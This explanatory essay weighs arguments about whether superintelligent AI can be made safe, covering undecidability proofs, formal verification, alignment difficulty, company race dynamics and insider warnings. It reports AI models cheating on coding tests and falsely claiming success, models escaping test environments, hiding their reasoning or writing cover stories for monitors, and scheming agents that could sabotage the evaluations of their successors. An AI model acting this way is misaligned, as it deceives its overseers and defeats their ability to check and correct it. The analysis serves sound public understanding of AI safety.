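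Suppose an inspector found that a leading laboratory had switched off its monitoring to save money, or had released a model without finishing the tests. Someone who relies on careful engineers would have less reason to be calm, but someone who thinks machines have no harmful motives could remain unconcerned, since they would expect the monitoring to find nothing. If the discovery raised the estimated chance of safeguards failing from 2 percent to 25 percent, a person who is 90 percent sure the hazard is real would raise their probability of catastrophe from 1.8 percent (0.90 × 0.02) to 22.5 percent. For a skeptic who gives the hazard a 2 percent chance of being real, the probability would rise from 0.04 percent to 0.5 percent, and it would stay at zero for anyone who rules the hazard out.

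Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026, in a post that Marcus reproduces, that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. LeCun contrasts competent builders who include the safeguards with careless ones who forget them. If Hubinger is right, this leaves out competent builders who do not know which safeguards would work. His statement should worry people who trust the engineers, as should the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents broke out of test environments. But it gives someone who doubts the danger itself, whatever the safeguards, no reason to think that a superintelligence would want anything harmful. Changing that person's mind would take a system that acquired a dangerous aim nobody had trained into it, and such a system would count as evidence even if its builders caught it at once.

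Pinker has accepted some dangers of AI and doubted others throughout. In the 2022 exchange he listed dangers he considers real, including mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people and fraud, and expected "policies and patches" to deal with each, as they have with falls, fires and drownings. Societies learned to prevent fires by experiencing many of them, and the same method should work for AI failures that are small enough to survive and study. It would not work if the first failure were too severe to survive, so Pinker's confidence in patches depends on his doubt that AI could ever fail on that scale. According to Robbins, Pinker and Alexander now agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. They still disagree sharply about how powerful the machines can become and whether people will keep control of the factories and power stations that the machines need.

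## Has it been proved that advanced AI cannot be made safe?

Safeguard skeptics accept the danger that Pinker and LeCun doubt, and the boldest argue that mathematics rules out a safe superintelligence. Their best theorem correctly shows that no single test can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. But this doesn't rule out building an advanced AI and showing that it is safe.

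### Questions that no program can answer

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. The *halting problem* is to work out which will happen, given the text of any program and its input. Running the program and waiting isn't enough, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day or might never stop.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a programmer had such a procedure, called Halts. She could then write a second program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program, uses Halts to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite of what Halts predicts. When she gives Contrary its own text, Contrary runs forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will run forever. Halts is wrong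 either way, so a procedure that is always right cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a problem *undecidable*.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem implies, for example, that no procedure can decide for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

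### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes in the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that answers "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" if it would not. The proof shows that no such procedure exists, however clearly people define harm:

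1. Suppose that Harm exists and always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot hurt anyone, and then runs a routine that does harm people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T finishes. It therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise does not.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm, without running it. "True" means that T halts, and "false" means that T runs forever.
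5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any other program, and that its language must include at least one operation that harms people. HaltHarm is a single program, and no procedure can decide for every input whether it will do harm. If a superintelligence resembles HaltHarm in this respect, nobody can predict in every situation whether it will hurt people.

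But being able to simulate any program is not enough to make a machine unpredictable in this way. In step 2, HaltHarm runs an arbitrary program in isolation, and the proof assumes this step is harmless whatever the program does. HaltHarm is unpredictable because its next instruction makes harm depend on whether the simulation finishes.

The Max Planck Society presented the theorem to the public in a stronger form, in a press release headlined *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The text of the release made a much weaker claim, that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would do harm. The paper itself had become more careful over the years. In a 2016 preprint, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. In the abstract of the published 2021 version, they call "total containment" impossible, and in a new passage they acknowledge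 that approximate methods have made progress on other undecidable problems. They conclude that, in the best case, people would have to live with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero.

### One program at a time

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published a rebuttal within weeks. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. This program is easy to prove safe because its only instruction prints text and it cannot repeat or do anything else. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that can decide whether any arbitrary program is safe, but engineers want to know whether particular programs are.

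Proving that a particular program is safe can still be very hard. Suppose a program tries every combination of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and harms people if it ever finds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This program has the same form as HaltHarm, and for more than 350 years nobody could say for certain whether it was safe. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed that no such numbers exist, so the program would search forever and hurt nobody. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the company's AI model Claude has since written a version of the proof that a computer can check, in 11 days and 13 million lines. Neither Wiles nor Claude needed a general solution to the halting problem.

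Some harmless programs cannot be proved harmless within a given set of axioms. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If such axioms are consistent, a program that searches them for a contradiction and does harm only if it finds one is harmless, but nobody can prove this from those axioms. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Gödel's theorem to argue that an AI could be safe even though its safety is unprovable within a given framework. This is correct for some designs, so developers have a reason to choose a design that does have a proof. It is not a reason to think that every useful design lacks one.

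Alfonseca and colleagues use an example that shows how much people can settle case by case and how fast the difficulty grows. Among all programs of a given size for a very simple kind of computer, the *busy beaver* is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No procedure can identify the busy beaver for every size. When the paper came out, about 40 programs of size five were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved them all with a computer-checked proof. But at size six, the record holder in the paper writes more than 10¹⁸²⁶⁷ symbols. Undecidability here means that the method has to become more complex without limit as the size increases. As Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't put any particular size out of reach.

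Developers could also use a cautious test that approves a program only after finding a proof that it is safe, and rejects everything else. The theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to tests that always answer and are never wrong in either direction. The cautious test would reject some harmless programs, including the one that searches for contradictions, but it would never approve a harmful one as long as its axioms and its definition of harm were right. Many compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, already work in a similar way, rejecting programs that they cannot show to be free of certain errors. The cautious test does not provide containment as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, because their definition requires that harmless machines be free to act. Someone worried about extinction could accept that limitation, provided that some useful AI passed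 the test.

### Could a useful AI pass?

Alfonseca and colleagues think a superintelligence could not be made safe through *formal verification*, the use of mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified. In their view, this method works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They argue that it would need all this to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, so restricting the design would defeat the purpose of building it.

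CSER replies that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, even if it is better than humans at every task they routinely face. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to work out.

CSER is right that a machine can have a general ability without using it in every possible way. The restriction would make AI agents less useful, though, since they are useful partly for writing and running new programs. A less limiting rule would let an agent run only programs that come with a proof of safety. Engineers could also verify a system by construction, which means starting from components that they have proved to have some property and combining them only in ways that they have proved to preserve it. Every system built this way has the property,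 so nobody has to examine the finished product from scratch. Developers do not build today's leading models this way. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network, and nobody chooses those numbers or knows what most of them do.

Undecidability is not the best argument against verifying such a network, because Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states. Without outside input, it must stop or return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps, so the halting problem for that computer is decidable. But with just 300 bits, 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could find the answer by running through the states.

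Some recent work therefore argues that verification requires too much computation, even where it is possible in principle. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results that support this argument. In 2017 Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that the time needed by every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In 2026 Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that for a simplified form of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the memory required can grow exponentially as well as the time.

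These are serious obstacles to verifying a large model after training, but they concern the worst case, the hardest networks of a given size. Airlines can solve scheduling problems that are NP-complete in general because the cases they face are not the hardest ones. Developers might likewise train networks structured to be easier to check, although nobody has done this for a leading model. The paper accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, but denies that such successes would amount to a general guarantee.

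*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that there are five barriers to safe AI: a safe system can't be found, checked, learned or stored, and training makes matters worse. For the first barrier, it presents a theorem that safe policies have *measure zero*. Roughly, this means that someone who picked a policy at random from a continuous range would have no chance of picking a safe one. Even if the theorem is correct, it doesn't establish what a deliberate search can find. Whole numbers also have measure zero among all numbers, but people find them easily because they don't choose at random. The theorem would matter if training resembled a random choice in the relevant respect, which has to be settled by studying training.

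### Yampolskiy's case that AI is uncontrollable

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues for a much broader claim, that humanity cannot "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of ..." under any of four kinds of control. He illustrates them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would do them good.

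Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox. Suppose an AI is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. Either way, he concludes, it is not under control. But a soldier couldn't carry out that order either, and this doesn't show that armies are uncontrollable. The paradox shows that some sentences cannot work as orders. A machine that rejected contradictory orders and followed the rest, including an order to shut down, would give people most of what they want from control.

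The case against delegated control is philosophical. Under delegated control, a superintelligence might do what humanity would want if people were wiser and had thought for longer. Yampolskiy objects that it would then be serving an imagined later humanity whose values might horrify the people alive now. That worry is real, but it depends on a disputed view about whether acting on someone's better judgment takes control away from them. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between the two extremes that trade safety against control and guarantee neither, but he offers no separate theorem about them. He also allows that a system with limited capability and autonomy "can still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

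Yampolskiy also gives a short proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict all its decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Safety usually requires a much weaker kind of prediction. Someone who cannot foresee a single move of a chess program can still prove that it will make only legal moves, if separate code checks every move against the rules before it is played.

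Much of the remaining evidence consists of results from other fields and quoted opinions that the problem looks hopeless. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that people call something "impossible" both when they have mathematically disproved it and when they can't see any way to do it. Yampolskiy sets out to prove mathematical impossibility, but most of the opinions he collects use the word in the second sense.

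*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a later survey, separates the theorems from the informal arguments. It lists dozens of results and marks whether each has a proof and whether the proof is rigorous. The survey carries unusual weight because Yampolskiy co-wrote it. The table shows six results that bear on safety.

| Claimed impossibility | Status in the survey | Limits that the survey notes |
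|---|---|---|
| Recognising every harmful superintelligence in advance | Proven | Follows from Rice's theorem |
| Keeping a superior intelligence under explicit control | Proof not rigorous; holds "under degenerate conditions" | Applies equally to controlling humans, and to self-control |
| Predicting exactly what a superhuman AI will do | Proof not rigorous | Relies on an unstated definition of "superhuman"; allows good but imperfect predictions |
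| Explaining every AI decision accurately and comprehensibly | Not proven | Treats an explanation as a formal proof |
| Switching off an intelligent agent | Not proven | Holds only under limited assumptions |
| Preventing all corruption of an AI's reward signal | Proven | Simplifying assumptions and enough cross-checking can avoid it |

The rigorous results in the table rule out perfect methods that work in every case. The claim closest to "nobody can control advanced AI" has one of the weaker proofs, and Brcic and Yampolskiy call for more research on whether implicit, aligned and delegated control are possible.

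Yampolskiy's statements are hard to reconcile unless the proofs rule out only complete safety. In the 2020 paper, he says that the control problem is not solvable, then says a page later that nobody knows its status with any confidence. In his 2021 reply to the objection that "AI Can't be Safe", he again treated the question as open. He also says in the 2020 paper that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI", which fits this reading, but he adds that this is not good enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

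### How small an error is small enough?

Yampolskiy's reason is that there is "no such thing as partial safety" where a failure could be existential. Taken literally, this would make a one-in-ten chance of extinction no worse than a one-in-a-billion chance. Brcic and Yampolskiy are more moderate. They hold that a 100 percent guarantee is impossible, partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world, but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. They leave open how much assurance is enough.

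The answer depends on how often people rely on the safeguard. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one harmful program in a million, and an AI submits a million harmful programs. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. With an error rate of one in a billion, the chance drops to about 0.1 percent. Both checkers are consistent with Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem, which requires only that some error remain.

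This calculation assumes that errors are random. A superintelligence trying to get past the checker would look for its mistakes, and might need only one. A low error rate on ordinary software therefore proves little about safety against an intelligent opponent. Alfonseca and colleagues also note that people open smartphone apps every day without worrying, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't start a nuclear war. The researchers doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

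A test that accepts only proofs is harder to fool, because even a clever opponent cannot validly prove a false statement from true assumptions, though it could still exploit a false assumption. Such a test used to be impractical because experts needed years to write the proofs.

### What people can now prove about software

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. By comparison, verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years.

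People can use such proofs even if they doubt the honesty of the AI that writes them. As Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately.

The proofs are strong within narrow limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux. There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of that size, so testing could not have covered them all. Rice's theorem did not rule this out, because Claude was proving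 things about particular programs. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, a processor type that is harder to model but much more widely used.

None of this comes close to proving that an AI system is harmless. A program can run without a single memory error and still guide a missile to the wrong city. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. Engineers can define exactly what it means for a program not to crash, since that happens inside a computer, but harm happens in the world, and no one has written a specification of it precise enough for a proof checker. Nor does anyone have a complete physical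 model of the world from which to derive the consequences of an AI's actions, an objection that Yampolskiy quotes from the researcher Jilk. Engineers would also have to verify the large neural network at the centre of the system, with the computational demands that Katz and Bergsträßer describe.

Developers could prove more modest claims about the ordinary software around the AI, such as that a program inside an isolated environment can never write to memory outside it, or that a shutdown command always stops the process. Neither proof requires defining harm or understanding the network. Work on this surrounding software has begun. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had a model translate the company's toolkit for building AI agents into formal mathematics, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They caution that finding bugs this way does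 not prove that the code is correct.

A barrier proved to work would block some of the ways a dangerous system could escape, however intelligent the system was, but the people allowed to open the barrier could still let it out. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by Yudkowsky as evidence that an AI able only to answer questions might persuade someone to do so.

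## Why might safeguards fail in practice even if they are possible?

Even if it is possible to make a superintelligence safe, developers might fail to do so for three reasons. A laboratory might build such a system before anyone has a method for aligning it. It might have a good method but be unable to distinguish it from a method that only looks good. Or it might know that its method works and skip it anyway, because the method takes, say, six months and a rival won't wait. Skeptics about safeguards often treat these as a single doubt, but each could be right on its own.

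Mild doubts about each step can combine into a large doubt about the whole process. Someone might think there is an 80 percent chance that researchers find a method in time, an 80 percent chance that they can then confirm it works, and an 80 percent chance that every company able to build superintelligence then uses it. The chance of all three is 0.8³ = 0.512, so this person should think the process has about a 49 percent chance of failing. The arithmetic is the same as in Shermer's chain of conditions, except that each extra condition here lowers the chance of safety rather than the chance of disaster. This estimate is slightly too pessimistic, because a method that nobody had confirmed could still work.

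### Systems that nobody designed

The best-known case for the first two doubts is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that Marcus found unconvincing on how extinction would happen. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Jakub Kraus's Lawfare review quotes their thesis that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. This condition makes the thesis a claim about practice, since they think a safe superintelligence could exist but that nobody is close to knowing how to make one.

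According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's argument starts with training, which adjusts a model's billions of numbers to make right answers more likely. Developers understand the resulting system about as well as a gardener who waters a plant understands its DNA.

Training selects for good behaviour and shapes the drives behind it only indirectly. Evolution shaped human drives in the same way. People who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, and their descendants inherited a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories. When those descendants learned to make whatever food they liked, they made sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. Developers who reward an AI for winning people's approval might likewise get a system that drugs people into expressing happiness once it has the power to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares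 argue that only a tiny fraction of the drives that training might produce would remain compatible with human wellbeing outside the training environment.

This last step has the same weakness as the theorem that safe policies have measure zero, because training may not choose among the possible drives at random. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, also thinks the comparison with evolution is weak. Most people still want children, and want their own rather than a genetically superior donor's, so what evolution selected for has survived a huge change of environment fairly well. Clymer adds that models trained to follow instructions when answering questions in English also follow them when programming or working in other languages.

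AI models don't reliably behave as their developers intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Newer models have replaced both. The results support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers don't get exactly what they train for, but cheating on a coding test is very different from having goals incompatible with human survival.

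### The first failure that matters

Even if Clymer is right about how training generalises, developers might be unable to confirm it in time. In their online supplement to the book, MIRI staff divide the future into Before, when no AI can kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when some AI can. Developers have to align the system Before, and the alignment has to hold After. Yudkowsky made the same point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". The supplement compares testing an AI Before to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of the country. The test is poor because the townspeople can still throw him out, whereas a real dictator could send the army to intimidate parliament.

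To trick an AI into believing it had a real chance to seize power, developers would need to know what would convince it and how its thinking would change as it became a superintelligence, and nobody can test a theory about that in advance.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk magazine in *More Was Possible*, rejects the idea that there will be only one attempt. In a passage quoted in Max Harms's *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Collier argues that if progress is continuous, even fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak similarly argues that lessons from current models apply to more powerful ones, so researchers can develop and evaluate safety techniques now. But Barak doubts that an approach with no sign of working today will work later, and says that safety "will not be solved on its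 own".

Gradual progress gives researchers more chances to learn, but at some point the AI still gains the ability to take over. A system that has learned to follow instructions would probably continue to behave well then, while one that behaves well only because people would catch it misbehaving might stop, and both could pass the same tests until that point. The step-by-step approach works if bad tendencies appear first in systems too weak to hide them. If systems learn to hide these tendencies before researchers learn to detect them, a long series of successful tests could be misleading.

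### Could AI do the alignment research?

Clymer hopes that AI systems will align their own successors. Developers would start with agents they can trust on research tasks that take a human expert a year, and ask them to build a system that people can trust with two-year tasks. The weaker agents could supervise the stronger one by working in large numbers, or by testing it on questions whose answers only they have seen, such as forecasts of past events. Each new system would then build the next, so none would have to align one vastly smarter than itself. Clymer expects plenty of labour for this, imagining 10,000 copies of an excellent researcher running at ten times human speed, which would do 100,000 researcher-years of work every year.

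Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such a system before alignment was solved. They say a human-level AI would fail to solve it, as humans have. Clymer replies that AI agents only need to be reliable on year-long research projects, and he sees no reason to be sure that training would make them treacherous on work so similar to what they had practised. He accepts that it might, and says the book's arguments are consistent with any probability of takeover between 10 and 90 percent.

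When each generation of AI systems aligns the next, every step must be very reliable for alignment to survive a long succession. If each step has a 95 percent chance of preserving alignment, and lost alignment never returns, alignment survives ten steps with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. At 99 percent per step, the probability is about 90 percent. Clymer expects alignment to improve along the way because partly aligned systems would build better aligned ones, but that requires somebody to notice the errors.

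Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the errors might go unnoticed even if no agent is *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. At each generation, the agents and their human colleagues have to estimate how likely the next system is to scheme. Unlike writing the code for an experiment, deciding what the experiment implies about a more capable system has no clear standard of success, and human judgment on such questions is systematically flawed. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

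Correct studies can still lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is safe but all depend on one theory of how AI agents behave. As an invented example, suppose each study would always find an honest system safe, and would also find a scheming system safe half the time. If the studies' errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss a scheming system is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. If the errors always occur together, the chance is 50 percent. After ten favourable reports, someone who initially put the probability of scheming at 20 percent should lower it to about 0.02 percent in the first case and 11 percent in the second.

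Other sciences recover from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory contradicted it. The mistake did little harm in the meantime, but with alignment, people might discover a mistaken safety assessment only after deploying the system. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how likely this is. They see two possible solutions, both with unsolved problems. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, or they could divide hard judgments into parts that people can check.

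AI can already do some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures and compares AI agents with 28 people who had each written a paper on the relevant failure. But the researchers chose failures that existing benchmarks or automated audits could measure, and they warn that the results may not extend to open-ended work that is hard to supervise, which is the kind Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

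Safeguards might fail in practice because companies are handing research to AI agents while people review very little of what the agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any time in August 2026. The company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. That might be enough if the monitors reliably picked out the 50 worst, but the monitors are also AI systems, so their reliability is in doubt too.

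### Ten degrees of difficulty

These disagreements are partly about how hard alignment is. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Sammy Martin, 2023) expands an informal scale by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. Each level names the method that would be sufficient to align an AI powerful enough to transform the world, and later methods build on earlier ones.

| Level | What would be enough |
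|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody sets a clearly bad goal |
| 2 | Careful human feedback on behaviour in many situations |
| 3 | Human feedback with AI-generated feedback added |
| 4 | Ways to supervise work that people cannot judge unaided |
| 5 | The same, with aligned AIs researching better supervision |
| 6 | Tools that detect deception in a system's internal processes |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
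| 8 | A theory worked out in advance, because experiments would be useless or unsafe |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible in principle |

From level 4 upwards, good behaviour is no longer reliable evidence of safety, because a system may have learned to please its evaluators. From level 8 upwards, systems gain ability so suddenly that earlier methods stop working. Only level 10 matches the claim that safe AI is mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument fits level 8 or 9. Clymer thinks level 2 is plausible and otherwise hopes for level 5. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone can rely on level 5 without first solving the supervision problem at level 4.

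A person can also assign probabilities across the difficulty scale, such as 30 percent to levels 1 to 3, 30 percent to levels 4 and 5, 20 percent to levels 6 and 7, and 20 percent to the rest. If researchers have mastered only the first three levels when superintelligence arrives, their methods then have a 70 percent chance of being inadequate. That chance falls to 40 percent if they have mastered five levels and to 20 percent if they have mastered seven. So two people who agree about the difficulty can still disagree about the outcome because they expect research to move at different speeds.

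In 2023, Martin placed the methods then in use between levels 2 and 3. He warned that an inadequate method still makes a system look aligned in the short term. If alignment were actually a level 6 problem, developers using level 3 methods could produce helpful, polite models and conclude that they had nearly solved it.

### Why careful companies might still race

Martin's scale measures technical difficulty, so it doesn't cover whether companies would use a method that worked. The argument that they wouldn't is that they face a *collective-action problem*, in which everyone would be better off if all companies held back, but each company does better if it doesn't.

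Suppose two companies can each take care or hurry. A company that gets ahead alone wins a prize worth 100, companies that finish level get 50 each, and one left behind gets 10. Multiplying the prize by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives these invented payoffs for the first company:

| | Rival takes care | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Company takes care** | 2% risk, payoff 49 | 10% risk, payoff 9 |
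| **Company hurries** | 10% risk, payoff 90 | 20% risk, payoff 40 |

The company does better by hurrying whether or not its rival does. If the rival doesn't hurry, the company gets 90 by hurrying instead of 49. If the rival does, it gets 40 instead of 9. The rival reasons the same way, so both hurry. Each then gets 40 instead of the 49 they would get if neither hurried, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent instead of 2.

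This calculation counts a catastrophe only as losing the prize. If the company also counts the catastrophe itself as a loss, hurrying is no longer worthwhile in either column once that loss exceeds about 513, roughly five times the prize. Anyone who seriously expected human extinction would surely put the loss higher than that. Greed therefore can't fully explain why people who believe in the danger keep racing, but distrust can. If a company thinks its rival racing alone would bring a 30 percent risk, and that joining in would reduce this to 20 percent, joining looks like the responsible choice. If every company thinks it is more careful than its rivals, they will all join the race for this reason.

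Companies have faced this kind of pressure. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a dispute in which the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, though it said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns. Human oversight also slows work. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude spends about 80 percent of its working sessions waiting for human input. If the company removed all the waiting, those sessions would finish five times as fast, so a competitor that kept people involved would fall behind.

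But companies do sometimes hold back. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and that it adopted new safety practices. This counts against the strongest form of the race argument, which holds that no company would ever slow down alone. It is weaker evidence about whether a company would accept a delay of years. Anthropic's decision not to release a stronger system called Model 2 is weaker evidence of restraint than OpenAI's delay. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026).

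In a collective-action problem, people can sensibly ask for a rule that binds everyone while refusing to stop alone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause in June 2026 as it prepared to go public, and that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Critics suspect that the companies want regulation that would protect them from new competitors. The requests are consistent with both that motive and a sincere wish for everyone to slow down.

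### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In his resignation statement, which Mathrubhumi printed at length, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race" because they believed no one else would act responsibly. He was still optimistic about coordination, and thought recent incidents had made agreements between American companies more viable.

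Coxon's report of his colleagues' beliefs is an observation, though readers can't check the private conversations behind it. His claim that systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power is a prediction, and so is his main worry about safeguards. He told Axios, for its *Scoop* on his resignation (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners". His evidence better supports the claim that the pressure exists than the claim that Anthropic has given in to it. He has some credibility on motive because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he kept his stake in OpenAI.

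Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was publicly agreeing with Coxon when he wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He was in a position to know this, so it is an observation, whereas his estimate of a greater than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is a prediction. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Axios urged readers to take the warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

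On November 24, Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources said that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

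The test results are observations, and they affect whether anyone can check a safeguard, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is of little use if the reasoning is false. But they come second-hand from anonymous sources, without the details an outsider would need to judge how often the failures occurred. The lack of a technical solution so far is also an observation, but it doesn't establish that researchers will fail to find one in time. The employees' fear that executives will choose profits over safety is a prediction, as is one researcher's warning that models smarter than people will be able to "trick us successfully".

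Both companies responded to Mills. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that it might in future slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. The spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Withholding a model stops the public from misusing it, but Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent working inside a company could influence the training of its successors and sabotage the tests meant to catch them.

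## What do experts say when danger and safeguards are asked about separately?

The insiders who have warned about AI chose to speak, so their statements can't show how common each doubt is among experts. Surveys could, but most collect a single probability of disaster, which combines the two judgments. In one recent survey, each expert estimated the probability of catastrophe with and without new safeguards. Two others mainly covered the danger and only touched on whether safeguards would work.

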